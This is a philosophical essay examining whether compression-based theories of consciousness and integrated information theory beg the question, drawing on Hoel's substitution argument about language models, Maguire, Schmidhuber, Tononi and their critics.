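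Their test of intelligence, which scores a system by how well it predicts English, gives a different result. The score depends only on behaviour, so replacing N with S does not change it. If consciousness were this score, the theory would be non-trivial and testable, but probably false, because a stroke can leave someone unable to follow a sentence but obviously in pain.

A theory could instead measure how short the running program is. Suppose N is 10 million bits long and S is 4 million. If the theory divides the length of the shortest program by the length of the running one, N scores 0.4 and S scores 1, though their reports are identical. Fagan's measure likewise scores a lookup table below a short program that gives the same answers.

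The theorist could avoid this by measuring the shortest description of whatever the system stores. A table that lists every answer S would give can be described briefly: run S on every input up to a certain length and write down the results. Its Kolmogorov complexity is hardly more than 4 million bits, however large the table is. Unfolding a network adds just as little, because the instruction "make 1,000 copies" is short. The replacements would then score about the same as S, and the conflict with their reports would largely disappear. But the theory would lose one of the main attractions of counting compression, the implication that a table is less conscious than a compact program.

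In Ruffini's Kolmogorov theory (KT), experience clearly depends on more than outputs. In their slides *Towards an algorithmic information theory of consciousness (KT)*, Ruffini, Lopez-Sola and Sanchez-Todo (2022) note that models may implement the same function in different ways and that "both aspects matter". They add that the program's structure determines the properties of the experience. KT can therefore predict different experiences for N and S, and Hoel would count it as false.

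KT's more cautious wording, that an agent "has (or at least reports)" structured experience, does not help much. A theory of reports alone can survive the replacement, but Hoel thinks theories that explain only why people claim to be conscious are at high risk of being trivial.

### Do limited resources rescue KT?

Ruffini discussed the unfolding argument in a 2022 paper. According to *Kolmogorov Theory References (with Abstract Summaries)*, the paper analyses "computational hierarchies and resource limits" and proposes refinements to theories based on causal structure.

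Computing systems form a hierarchy because some can do things that others cannot, whatever their programming. A network with feedback can tell whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s, because it needs to remember only one bit as it reads. An unfolded version with 1,000 copies fails on a string of 1,001 symbols, so the two are not equivalent for inputs of unlimited length. But every experiment ends, and an engineer can in principle include enough copies to last until then.

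A better reply appeals to limits on resources. At a thousand steps a second, unfolding one minute of a brain's activity would take 60,000 copies of the brain. Evolution could not have produced such an animal, and KT is a theory of agents that have to manage with limited memory and energy. Lookup tables would need far more resources. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, julianrdcosta's reply to Hoel, calculates the size of a table that could replace Pythia 12b, a fairly small language model. The model takes up about 40 gigabytes, and the table would take up about 10^9641 bytes. julianrdcosta argues that because nobody could build the table and observe its behavior, there are no inferences about it for a theory to conflict with.

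Hoel answered in the comments that what counts as falsification should not depend on limits on resources. If physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, he argued, the theory would be in trouble even if the machine were too big to build. He added that the table is only one possible replacement, and that the shortest program or a network with one hidden layer would also work.

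Hoel is right that a theory is not protected from a counterexample just because the counterexample would take too many resources to build. But his imaginary machine would refute general relativity only because we know what it would do. We know what the table would output, but whether it would be conscious is in dispute. If a theorist says that it would not be, the table's size makes no difference to either side.

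### Theories about learning

Hoel thinks a theory can avoid this problem if it bases consciousness on continual learning. A person who hears the same riddle twice solves it faster the second time, while a fixed lookup table gives the same response both times. An experiment that tests learning would therefore tell the two apart. The table could copy the person if it received the whole history along with the riddle, but Hoel says it would then be receiving different inputs and would no longer be a fair replacement.

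This matters for compression theories because some of them are partly about learning. Schmidhuber's agent gets a reward for improving its compressor, and a KT agent has an updater that revises its model. Hoel's list of the best candidates includes theories in which a system keeps updating a model of the world. By his standards, a theory that identifies consciousness with getting better at compressing should do better than one that identifies it with compression itself.

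But the argument about the shortest program seems to cover learners too. Let f be the function from everything a person has ever sensed to what the person does next. The shortest program for f also learns, though it may store what it learns quite differently from a brain. A theory whose predictions depend on how a system learns can then make different predictions for the program and the brain, and Hoel's step 3 applies again. Hoel acknowledges that he has ruled out only fixed replacements for learning systems.

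Hoel's main conclusion was that current language models are not conscious, because they do not change as people use them and a fixed system can replace them. In the later paper he concedes that developers could escape this proof by adding a minimal form of learning to a model. That addition would not show that the model is conscious, because Hoel treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

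### Is a trivial theory a circular one?

Hoel assumes that trivial theories are false, because otherwise there would be no scientifically informative theory of consciousness. jackmastermind points out in *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails* that a theory can be uninformative and still be true, and compares consciousness with water. If early chemists had counted anything that looks like water as water, they could have "refuted" the theory that water is H2O with a glass of pure alcohol. They should have concluded instead that looks are a poor test for water. A compression theorist could likewise say that a lookup table's reports are a poor test for consciousness.

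In an earlier response, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, the same writer, jacktlab, questions whether there is a gap between experience and the evidence for it. He or she argues that nobody faults the kinetic theory of heat for explaining only why the mercury in a thermometer rises, and not whether the gas is really hot. If experience is whatever produces reports of experience, then finding what produces the reports is finding experience. Hoel replied that this is illusionism, which he considers an extreme position, and that it would not make language models conscious either.

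Triviality resembles begging the question, and critics call both circular. Doerig and colleagues say it is circular to insist that only a robot with feedback is conscious, since the only reason to believe this is that one already accepts IIT. Hoel says that a trivial theory ends up being used to evaluate its own test and is "circular or arbitrary". In both cases, someone who doubts the theory gets no independent reason to accept it.

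Begging the question is a different fault from triviality. An argument begs the question if it assumes its conclusion, whereas a theory is trivial if no test could count against it. Suppose somebody argues that consciousness is in the pineal gland because that is where the soul has its experiences. The argument begs the question, but surgeons could still test the claim by removing the gland and asking the patient whether they are still conscious. Conversely, a philosopher could argue from how people use the word "conscious" that whatever acts conscious is conscious. That theory is trivial, but the argument need not assume its conclusion. So showing that a compression theory is hard to test does not show that the arguments for it are circular.

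## Do the arguments from compression assume what they set out to prove?

Whether an argument begs the question depends on people's reasons for believing its premises. Settling the charge against the compression theories requires setting out their arguments step by step. It also requires a fairly exact definition of begging the question, because people often use the phrase for any argument that fails to convince them.

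### When does an argument beg the question?

The simplest way to beg the question is to repeat the conclusion in other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* takes an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, in which someone argues that unlimited freedom of speech benefits the state because it is good for the community for everyone to be perfectly free to express their opinions.

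A single contested word can make an argument beg the question. Suppose two people agree that murder is wrong, but only one of them thinks execution is murder. If she argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder, she assumes the point they disagree on.

In both examples the conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise doesn't help anyone who doubts the conclusion. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, defines an argument as circular for a person with certain evidence if that person cannot have a justified belief in the premises without already having a justified belief in the conclusion.

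An argument can beg the question even if its conclusion is not among its premises. Sgaravatti gives a pattern that can be used to argue for any conclusion. For example, one could argue that either the soul is immortal or it is raining, that either the soul is immortal or it is not raining, and that the soul is therefore immortal. The argument is valid, but the weather can support only one of the premises, so anyone who justifiably believes both must already have another reason to think that the soul is immortal.

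Because the definition refers to a person's evidence, an argument can beg the question for one person but not another. In one of Sgaravatti's examples, a spectator sees Jones kick a ball between two posts, concludes that Jones has scored a goal, and infers that a football match is taking place rather than a film rehearsal. The spectator could not know it was a goal without already knowing it was a match. But someone who hears from a reliable friend that Jones has scored can reasonably infer that there was a match.

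Under this definition, compression theorists don't beg the question merely by including a premise that links data processing to experience. Any valid argument from how a system processes data to what it feels needs such a premise, for example "whatever compresses data in this way has experiences". If including one were a fault, every argument of this kind would beg the question. (Ruffini takes the existence of experience as an axiom rather than deriving it.) Critics have to show that nobody would have a reason to believe the linking premise without already believing the conclusion.

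### Three faults that look similar

An argument with a missing step may have good premises, but its conclusion does not follow from them. Chalmers found a missing step in the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a central "workspace" makes it available to many specialised processors. Baars may be right about which information becomes conscious, but Chalmers says the theory leaves unanswered the "bridging question" of why widely available information should be experienced. Simply asserting that it is experienced would make the argument valid, but would beg the question, because a doubter has no reason to accept the new premise.

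Theorists can also change the subject by explaining something easier and calling it consciousness. Chalmers complains that papers on consciousness commonly open with the mystery of subjective experience, then present a theory of something more tractable, such as how people report their mental states, and conclude that consciousness is tractable after all. He calls this a "bait-and-switch", since the theory may be completely right about reports without explaining experience.

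A stipulation is a decision about how to use a word, such as Fagan's decision to call a ratio of output to storage "operational consciousness". Nobody can refute a stipulation, and it does no harm unless somebody then goes back to using the word in its ordinary sense, which is equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of concluding that death is happiness because each is "the end of life", where "end" means finish for death and purpose for happiness.

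These faults can occur together. *Petitio principii and circular argumentation* (2010) holds that "begging the question" covers many different situations, which have to be judged case by case.

### A charge without a published prosecutor

No critic appears to have published the charge against the Maguires or Schmidhuber argument by argument. *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?* (2020), for example, summarises both theories in a discussion of consciousness in machine learning. The closest published criticism is Chalmers's complaint that Crick and Koch assumed a connection between binding and experience. Anyone assessing the charge therefore has to reconstruct it, and the theorists may fairly object that they did not intend all of these passages as proofs.

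The computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a useful test in 1976. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his complaint that a programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question", and should instead call it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something. The blog Conscious Entities reports a similar complaint by Raymond Tallis, a critic of brain-based theories of the mind, about the "smart" bomb that "hunts down" its target. Such words are often harmless shorthand, but an argument has a problem if it convinces people only when it contains them.

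The test works well on a short argument in Maguire and Maguire, who write that a person who finds a pattern in a stimulus can "understand" it, and explain in brackets that this means experiencing it:

1. To compress a stimulus is to understand it.
2. To understand a stimulus is to experience it.
3. So to compress a stimulus is to experience it.

The argument's first premise is that a system understands if it finds a shorter description that predicts well, and its second is that anything that understands is conscious. If "understand" only means finding such a description, the first premise is true by definition, but the second restates the conclusion. If it means what happens to a person when a sentence suddenly makes sense, the second premise is plausible, because that is an experience. But then there is no reason to accept the first, since a program could find a shorter description without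 having such an experience. The argument either begs the question or uses "understand" in two senses.

The Maguires' best reply is that they were not arguing for the conjecture at that point. They introduce the passage with the words "according to", and are working out what the conjecture implies about apples and colours. The reply is fair, but it means support for the conjecture has to come from elsewhere.

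### Amy's hypothesis

Maguire and Maguire introduce Amy, their assembly of neurons or logic gates, to answer Chalmers's question of why consciousness feels like anything at all. An observer can compress Amy's behaviour by supposing that it comes from a single self that has feelings. The Maguires raise the obvious objection themselves: why should forming a hypothesis result in experience? They answer that Amy holds the hypothesis too. Set out in full, the argument is:

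1. The hypothesis that Amy is a self with feelings compresses Amy's behaviour.
2. Amy holds this hypothesis about itself.
3. Understanding the hypothesis that one is feeling something is the same thing as feeling it.
4. So Amy feels something.

The first two premises don't beg the question, because feelings appear in them only as the content of a hypothesis. A weather program can hold the hypothesis that it is raining when it is not. Experience enters as a fact in the third premise, for which the Maguires give no separate reason. Chalmers's question is why a system that models itself as having feelings should really have them. According to the third premise, modeling itself this way is the same as having feelings. Nobody who still had the question would accept this, so the argument begs the question against the people it is meant to persuade.

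The premise does have some appeal. Most hypotheses can be false, but hypotheses about your own feelings may be an exception, because if it seems to you that you are in pain, it is hard to see how you could be wrong. However, "seems" can describe either an experience, as when a tooth seems to throb, or a judgement, as when a doctor reads a chart and it seems to her that the patient has a fever. If Amy experiences what seems to be pain, she certainly feels something, but then the second premise already assumes the conclusion. If she only judges that she is in pain, the second premise is easy to accept but the third is not.

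People sometimes misjudge their own feelings. Suppose a man notices that he has slammed three doors and snapped at two colleagues, and concludes that he is angry. His conclusion is the kind of self-model the Maguires describe, because it compresses his observations of his own behaviour. But he may only be hungry, and if he is angry, he was angry before he worked it out. The Maguires could reply that Amy's hypothesis is a model that guides everything Amy does, not just an occasional thought. That difference is real, but they would still have to explain why it turns a judgement into a feeling.

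The name "Amy" also makes the argument more persuasive. The Maguires refer to the assembly as "she", and it is easy to credit somebody called Amy with feelings. If the assembly were called Assembly 12 and its hypothesis G0034, the argument would describe a stored pattern that represents a single source of the assembly's outputs and improves its predictions of them. Using G0034 might still be the same as feeling something, but nothing in that description suggests it.

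The story of Amy works better as an answer to what Chalmers, in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, calls the meta-problem, which is to explain why we think consciousness is hard to explain. A system whose model of itself included feelings, but no account of how its parts produced them, would probably insist that it had feelings and find them baffling. This is a promising explanation of why people are puzzled, but it doesn't explain experience itself unless there is nothing further to explain.

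Dennett thinks that there is nothing further to explain, and he and Chalmers can each be accused of begging the question. *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers's reply to 26 articles about his 1995 paper, criticises Dennett for giving little argument for this view. But in a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Chalmers’ theory of consciousness* (2019), Chalmers also grants "some justice" to the response that he himself gives no argument that something more than functions needs explaining. The third premise therefore begs the question against Chalmers but perhaps not against Dennett, as Sgaravatti's definition allows. This does little to help the Maguires, because they introduced Amy to address Chalmers's question.

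They have a better reply, which is that the third premise is the conclusion of a longer argument. Their paper ends with a list of what the compression conjecture explains, including why evolution should have given brains consciousness and why experience seems to have a single point of view. If the conjecture explains these things better than its rivals do, that is a reason to accept the identity, much as chemists had reasons to accept that water is H2O without deducing it from the meaning of "water". But on this reading the example of Amy only illustrates the identity and gives no additional reason to believe it.

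### Remembering red

If nobody could give an objective description of a quale, it would be hard to maintain that qualia are compression. Maguire and Maguire argue from memory that this worry is mistaken:

1. We remember what experiences are like, so we can tell that today's red bus looks like yesterday's.
2. We could not remember a quale unless the brain had recorded it in some informational form.
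3. Bits can describe anything that the brain records in informational form.
4. So bits can describe a quale, and a book could contain the description.

This argument does not beg the question. Its first premise mentions experience, but people on all sides agree that we remember our experiences. Someone who thinks that experience is more than information processing can accept the premise without giving up that view.

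The argument from compression skips a step. To remember a red bus, the brain must store something that lets it recognise or recall the experience, but this need not be a record of the experience itself. A cloakroom ticket marked 47 lets the attendant find your coat without describing it. The brain might likewise store a code for red that brings the experience back or marks a new one as similar. If so, a complete list of the brain's codes would leave out what red is like.

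The argument does show that experience affects the brain. If what red is like made no difference to the brain, it could not affect what we remember or say about red. This is awkward for anyone who believes that experience has no physical effects. However, the argument does not show that experience is compression, since many things affect the brain without being compression.

The Maguires add that without such records every experience would seem random and meaningless, because there would be no earlier ones to compare it with. But an experience can be meaningless and still be felt. In 2016 Maguire and colleagues put this more cautiously, writing that each feeling would seem to be happening for the first time. Even so, someone with no memory who stubbed a toe every morning would still feel pain each time, though it would always come as a surprise.

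The 2016 paper also uses the memory premise to support a different conclusion. In 2010 the premise was supposed to show that a book could contain a full description of red. In 2016 it shows only that some language can represent qualia, and Maguire and colleagues deny that the language of science can express them. These positions are hard to combine, since a record in the brain is the sort of thing that neuroscientists describe. The premise does not favour either position or settle whether a quale is a form of compression.

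The Maguires could answer that they were only trying to remove an objection to their theory, which they can do without giving a positive reason for it. This is the best defence of the passage, and it leaves the missing step as the only problem.

### A flame and a chair

A flame that touches the leg of a chair leaves a black mark, but it would be odd to say that the chair has experienced the flame. Maguire and Maguire explain the difference between an effect and an experience by compression:

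1. Burning one leg of the chair has no effect on the other legs, leaves no memory except the mark, and does not lead the chair to model its own response.
2. So the chair compresses nothing about the flame.
3. Only something that compresses information about an event can experience it.
4. So the chair does not experience the flame.

The third premise is half of the compression conjecture, so this argument cannot be a reason to believe the conjecture. We could instead use chairs to test the conjecture. We are confident that they feel nothing, and the conjecture implies this, so it passes. This is a legitimate test, but an extremely easy one. Chairs also lack nerves, blood and goals, so theories that tie consciousness to any of these would pass too.

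The Maguires ask whether the conjecture can justify the intuition that chairs are not conscious. They cannot also use that intuition as evidence for the conjecture, because they would then be reasoning in a circle, like Descartes's believer, who trusts the Bible because it is the word of God and believes in God because the Bible says so.

A harder test would be something that has the features the chair lacks but that most people think feels nothing. One example is an office building whose fire system closes doors on every floor when it detects heat in one room. The system logs the event, lowers the alarm threshold for that room, and uses its records to predict how quickly its own sprinklers will respond next time. The Maguires would have to say that the building feels the fire a little. People who find this absurd will suspect that the chair lacks something besides compression. Comparing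 a chair with a person cannot show that they are wrong, because the two differ in so many ways.

The Maguires then write that people do feel a burn because the compression in their brains reflects "an understanding of what it feels like to be burned". This begs the question, because there must be something it feels like to be burned before anyone can understand what it feels like. The explanation therefore relies on the feeling it is supposed to explain.

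The Maguires present their claim about the chair as a prediction of their theory, not a proof of it, and deriving a prediction from a conjecture is not circular. But they mistakenly attribute the prediction to algorithmic information theory, when it comes entirely from their conjecture. The mathematics concerns strings and the programs that produce them, and has no theorem about what chairs or people feel.

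### What pain sensors detect

Schmidhuber's argument is about behaviour. When Carmichael asked him whether his artificial agents had qualia, he described simulations in which some agents hunt others:

1. When one agent hits another, the second agent's pain sensors give a higher reading.
2. The second agent learns to predict such hits and to avoid them, for instance by hiding behind the equivalent of a curtain.
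3. An agent that learns to avoid something does not like it.
4. So the agent does not like getting hurt.

The argument introduces experience through the words "pain" and "like". In Schmidhuber's description, an agent with a low battery receives negative numbers from its "hunger sensors" and learns to reach the charging station in time. It also learns to keep a similar signal from its pain sensors low. If we call that signal G0034, we can say that the agent hides because hiding keeps G0034 low. A route planner that gives every toll road a penalty of 5 will also avoid toll roads, but we don't conclude from this that it dislikes them.

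If the argument relies on words like "pain", it begs the question in the same way as the argument that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. Everybody agrees that pain feels bad, but the dispute is about whether the sensors detect pain in that sense.

Schmidhuber's best reply is an argument from analogy. We cannot feel a dog's pain, but we infer it from how the dog limps, yelps and avoids whatever hurt it. He says that his agents' behaviour is at least qualitatively similar to that of people and higher animals. The argument is not circular, because a doubter can check the similarity without first agreeing that the agents feel anything.

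The analogy is weak, however. Dogs also have nerves and brains much like ours, inherited from shared ancestors, while the agents resemble us mainly in avoiding certain signals, which the route planner does too. The argument still needs a step from avoiding something to minding it. Carmichael had asked what it is like to be such an agent, so an answer that covers only behaviour also fails to address the question.

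Schmidhuber proposed to call an agent conscious while its symbol for itself is active. This stipulation makes no claim about feelings. But *Driven by Compression Progress* adds that the explanation apparently keeps every essential aspect of our intuitive concept of consciousness. A stipulated definition cannot show that, and for many people the most essential aspect is what it is like to have an experience. Schmidhuber later used the word in its full ordinary sense when he told Carmichael that his systems had been conscious for 25 years and that he thought they had qualia.

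Schmidhuber also told Carmichael that he answers provocative questions from audiences by saying that his company makes androids and that he is a prototype. He then adds, "I may not have consciousness, but I am good at faking it." The joke works because the audience can imagine something that acts conscious but is not, a possibility he leaves out of his argument about pain.

### Consciousness that depends on an observer

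By 2015 and 2016 the Maguires and their co-authors had a different theory, in which an observer attributes consciousness to a system that is too complex to predict in any other way. As an account of when people treat something as conscious, it assumes nothing about experience and may well be right in many cases. But treating something as an agent does not always mean believing that it feels. Journalists call the stock market nervous because nobody can follow every trader, and readers don't take them to mean that the market feels anything.

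The philosopher John Searle's objection to information theories of consciousness bears on this version. In a January 2013 review of a book by Christof Koch, Searle contrasted mountains, which exist whatever anybody thinks, with money and marriage, which exist only relative to observers. *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013) quotes the passage. Searle holds that consciousness is independent of observers, as mountains are, but that the information in a device depends on them, as money does. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that a photodiode "by itself knows nothing", and that its state is information only for a conscious observer who knows what the device does.

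Searle went further in a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, where he argued that all information depends on conscious minds. If he is right, explaining consciousness by information processing is circular, because information already requires consciousness. This charge of circularity is much more general and would apply to every compression theory.

The objection that compression depends on an interpreter does not succeed against the 2010 theory, in which a brain compresses data whether or not anyone is watching. A compressed weather log is about rain only for somebody who knows the code, but a brain uses its own code to guide its own body. When a frog's brain reduces a moving speck of light to a short signal and the frog catches a fly, nobody has to interpret the signal. Searle could say that this is causation and not information, but the Maguires need only causes of this kind.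 The objection has more force against an ordinary file compressor, because its output is a shorter version of a letter only to the people who use it.

Searle's contrast is much more damaging to the later theory, because Maguire and colleagues themselves make consciousness relative to an observer. They write that consciousness, in both their theory and Tononi's, is a measure of how sophisticated an information processor is "relative to its environment", not an objective phenomenon. This makes consciousness rather like money, which can exist in this way only because there are already people with minds to value it.

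If the observer must also be conscious, then your consciousness depends on mine, and mine depends on that of somebody who cannot take me apart, possibly you. The theory then uses consciousness to explain consciousness. If the observer can be a program, the theory does not presuppose experience. For example, the software behind a security camera might track a passer-by as one thing with a destination, because this predicts the video better than following each pixel. But it is a mystery what the software's method has to do with whether the passer-by feels cold. So the theory either begs the question or changes the subject from having experiences to ascribing them.

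Maguire and colleagues see at least part of this problem, since they concede in the 2016 paper that attribution leaves out consciousness as we feel it. In doing so, they rightly give up the inference from attribution to experience. They then try to account for the felt aspect with their desert island story.

But in the story you imagine that you are stranded yourself, so at least one of the islanders is conscious from the beginning. If both were robots that had to predict each other, each would gain by modelling the other, and itself, as an agent. The story gives no reason to think that either robot would feel anything, unless modelling oneself as having feelings is the same as having them, which is the unsupported premise in the argument about Amy.

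They also ask whether you could regard your companion as a philosophical zombie, a being that acts exactly like a person but has no experience. They answer that her behaviour forces you to model her as conscious. It probably would, but a zombie would by definition behave the same way, so having to model her as conscious is no evidence that she is not a zombie.

Maguire and colleagues were more careful about zombies in 2015. They wrote that if consciousness is equivalent to compression, then any two systems that carry out the same compression should count as equally conscious. Chalmers would accept that conditional but deny that consciousness is equivalent to compression. Maguire and colleagues also wrote that compressionism "cannot and does not seek to eliminate the hard problem". Since they do not claim to derive experience from compression, the charge of circularity does not apply to the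 2015 paper. For the same reason, the paper gives no independent support for the premise that Amy's argument needs.

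## Does integrated information theory assume its conclusion?

Compression theorists start with something brains do and argue towards experience, and their arguments tend to fail at the step that introduces experience. In integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi instead starts with experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it. In their 2025 overview, Tononi and Boly call this approach "consciousness-first" and reject the usual attempt to "conjure phenomenology out of physics". IIT therefore doesn't have to derive experience from anything, but it still has to connect experience with physical systems, and a premise that makes this connection can also beg the question.

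### From axioms to postulates

Tononi and Boly start from the claim that experience exists. They list five properties that they believe every conceivable experience has, and call them axioms. Each axiom has a matching postulate, which restates the property as a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. The postulates concern "cause-effect power", the ability to affect things and be affected by them.

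| Axiom | What it means for an experience | What the postulate requires of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for whoever has it | It has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state picks out a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | It is one whole | It does this as a whole, not as separate parts |
| Exclusion | It has definite limits | It consists of a definite set of units, no more and no fewer |
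| Composition | It has a structure, such as a hand resting on a book | Smaller groups of its units have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

A property counts as an axiom only if nobody can conceive of an experience without it. Space fails this test, because one can imagine an experience that consists only of a smell. The sense of self fails too, since people can lose it while absorbed in a film.

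Tononi and Boly call the last step the explanatory identity. In their view, an experience is identical to the system's cause-effect structure, the web of causes and effects whose total integration is Φ. They expect this structure to account for how the experience feels "with no additional ingredients".

### One bedroom and two triangles

According to integrated information theory's axiom of integration, every experience is unified. Someone who looks round a bedroom sees its left and right sides together, and Tononi and Boly find it inconceivable that one person could have the left half of an experience while somebody else has the right half. They argue that even if a flash and a bang seem unrelated, anyone who experiences both together has a single experience, a "flashbang".

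The matching postulate introduces φ, the loss when a system is divided at its weakest point. In a simplified example with invented numbers, six neurons form two triangles joined by a weak connection. Dividing a triangle loses 2 units and cutting the weak connection loses 0.1, so φ is 2 for each triangle and 0.1 for the six neurons together. IIT therefore counts each triangle as a separate system with a trace of consciousness, and does not count the six neurons together as a conscious system.

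If the explanatory identity is true, the bedroom looks like one scene because the neurons responsible form a whole whose causes and effects cannot be divided without loss. On this view, the unity of the scene is the same thing as that indivisibility.

The axiom is hard to deny partly because the flashbang rule leaves nothing that could count against it. Whatever a person experiences together is one experience, just as all the stones in a heap are in one heap. But the stones in a heap need not affect one another, and the postulate requires that the neurons do. The certainty of the axiom does not carry over to the postulate, because "irreducible" means "experienced together" in the axiom and "impossible to divide without losing cause-effect power" in the postulate. Cerullo similarly objects that the axiom confuses integration with what philosophers call the unity of consciousness.

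The choice of the weakest point also needs a reason, and Tononi and Boly appeal to the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". If they averaged the loss over all 31 ways of dividing the six neurons in two, the six would score about 3, more than either triangle, and would count as one conscious system instead of two. The number of conscious systems therefore depends on a principle about existence that is not in the axioms.

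### Are the axioms self-evident?

The philosopher Tim Bayne attacks the axioms themselves. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, which discusses his 2018 paper, he expects an axiom to be self-evident and to constrain theories of consciousness, and he argues that each of IIT's axioms fails at least one of these requirements. If "consciousness exists intrinsically" means only that consciousness is real, it rules out almost nothing, because nearly every theory agrees. If it means that an experience depends on nothing outside the person who has it, externalists reject it, because they think that what an experience is like depends partly on the person's surroundings or history. Bayne also doubts that the unity of experience is obvious to someone who hears a tone while their foot hurts.

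Another philosopher, Hedda Hassel Mørch, replied that the axioms need only be self-evident to people who attend to their own experience. She pointed out that externalists mostly have other reasons for their view, such as wanting consciousness to fit with the rest of science. She also suggested that evidence for a postulate could support the axiom behind it. Since the axiom is meant to support the postulate, this would be circular unless the evidence came from outside the theory, for example from what people report when they wake up. Mørch grants that such evidence is available only for people and fairly similar animals. For machines and more distant animals, IIT has to rely on its axioms.

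Bayne's answer is strongest here. Attending to experience may show people what their own is like, and perhaps what all human experience has in common, but it is hard to see how it could show what an octopus's experience must be like. Tononi and Boly's test is meant to cover every conceivable experience, but people can conceive of only some experiences, which was Nagel's point about bats. If the axiom means only that whatever an octopus experiences together, it experiences together, then it is surely true but tells us very little.

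If Bayne is right, IIT's premises are weak but not circular, because none of the axioms, as he reads them, presupposes that consciousness is integrated information.

Colin Klein, a philosopher who agrees with most of Bayne's criticism, suggested a way to keep the axioms. Euclid's axioms once seemed to describe space itself, but mathematicians now treat them as defining one kind of geometry among several, and physicists find out which kind fits the world. IIT's axioms could likewise define a kind of system, and evidence would have to show whether conscious beings are systems of that kind. This proposal avoids circularity, but the axioms would no longer be a reason to believe the theory.

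### The photodiode and its rival

Cerullo mainly criticizes Tononi's photodiode thought experiment, particularly the idea that a person is more conscious than a photodiode because they rule out more alternatives. Cerullo calls this the principle of information exclusion and objects that Tononi supports it only by intuition. Brains do distinguish among many possible states, but they would do so whether or not this made them conscious, because their job is to represent the world.

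The 2014 version of IIT included the principle that consciousness involves ruling out alternatives in its axiom of information. The axiom began "Consciousness is information" and added that an experience of darkness is what it is by differing from an immense number of others. Cerullo accepts that every experience is particular, but denies that people discover by attending to an experience that it is what it is because of these differences. His objection amounts to a charge of begging the question, and it is fair, because people who doubt that consciousness has to do with ruling out alternatives have no reason to accept an axiom that states it.

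In the 2025 overview, the axiom is only that every experience is specific, and its difference from other experiences follows from that. This is a real improvement, but the contested idea is still in the theory. Tononi and Boly's measure of information gives a system credit for having many possible states, so the claim that having many possible states matters to consciousness is now part of the postulate and needs support there.

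Cerullo invented a rival theory, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, to show how little the photodiode example proves. It identifies consciousness with information that travels in loops, and measures it by "Omicron", the circulation in a whole system beyond the circulation in its parts. The theory distinguishes a person from a photodiode because signals from a dark room circulate many times between the person's cortex and thalamus, while a photodiode has no loops. Like IIT, it also implies that cutting the main connection between the halves of the brain leaves two conscious systems and that the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience, both of which Tononi counts as successes for IIT.

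Cerullo calls the theory he invented trivial, which is a little unfair, since the neuroscientist Victor Lamme has long defended a serious theory that ties consciousness to feedback in the brain. But the comparison does show that split brains and the cerebellum support IIT no more than they support a theory about feedback loops. This weakens the evidence for the explanatory identity, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned in a circle.

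### Is Φ a measure of something else?

Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, argue that Φ measures how effectively a varied network passes information around as a whole, and that it is a mistake to identify this with consciousness. Doing so, they say, commits IIT to attributing consciousness to large power grids, gene networks and social networks.

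*IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (Tononi, Boly and colleagues, 2022) replies that the theory is not about transferring information. For example, the inactive grid of logic gates can have high Φ although no signal moves through it. Merker and colleagues could answer that Φ then measures a capacity for transfer. Tononi and Boly respond to the social network example by arguing that conscious systems cannot overlap, so a group of conscious people cannot itself be conscious. This argument does not cover a power grid, which contains no people.

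Even if Merker and colleagues are right about what Φ measures, the identity could still be true. A thermometer responds to the motion of molecules and still measures temperature. Anyone who argues that Φ measures information transfer, and *therefore* not consciousness, begs the question against IIT by assuming that consciousness is not a kind of information transfer. The objection also depends on the premise that power grids feel nothing, which is the same sort of intuition that Aaronson relies on in his objection about the grid of logic gates.

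Barrett and colleagues argued in 2026 that Φ has no definite value for real brains. Their criticism concerns how Φ is calculated from the postulates. Tononi and Boly acknowledge that a complete analysis is possible only for idealised systems, and that real ones require assumptions and approximations. So even someone who accepts every postulate cannot yet test the identity by comparing a brain's Φ with the subject's experience.

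### A footprint under the window

The philosopher Niccolò Negro deals most directly with circularity. In *Can the Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness from Consciousness Itself?*, Negro accepts for the sake of argument that the axioms are true and asks whether IIT can explain them without circular reasoning.

Suppose you find a footprint outside your window and infer that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. Scientists often reason this way, and it is harmless. The reasoning becomes viciously circular if someone doubts that the mark is a footprint and you reply that it must be one because there was a burglar.

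In IIT, the unity of experience is evidence for the integration postulate, and the postulate explains the unity. Bayne mentioned people with associative agnosia, who may see a key well enough to draw it but cannot recognise it, as a possible case of experience without unity. If Tononi replied that their experience must be unified because their brains are integrated, he would be reasoning in a vicious circle. But Negro thinks IIT can avoid this, because Tononi can appeal to what experience is like without mentioning brains.

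The harder problem is that a roofer could have left the footprint. You may still suspect a burglar, because burglaries are common in your street and nobody has booked a roofer. IIT needs similar background knowledge to justify its postulates over others. Negro gives the example of a postulate that a mechanism contributes to consciousness only if its information reaches a global module, which binds together information from many sources. That would also explain why the bedroom looks like one scene. Tononi could reject this postulate because it isn't about causes and effects, but Negro also offers one that is about them, on which a mechanism contributes if it fuses the causal powers of its parts.

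Tononi and Boly accept that the postulates are not certain. Denying an axiom is supposed to lead to absurdity, but they concede that denying a postulate does not. They present the whole theory as an attempt at a "good explanation" of the facts about consciousness. They also state some of the background assumptions that Negro asks for, including that a real world exists outside experience and that to be is to have cause-effect power.

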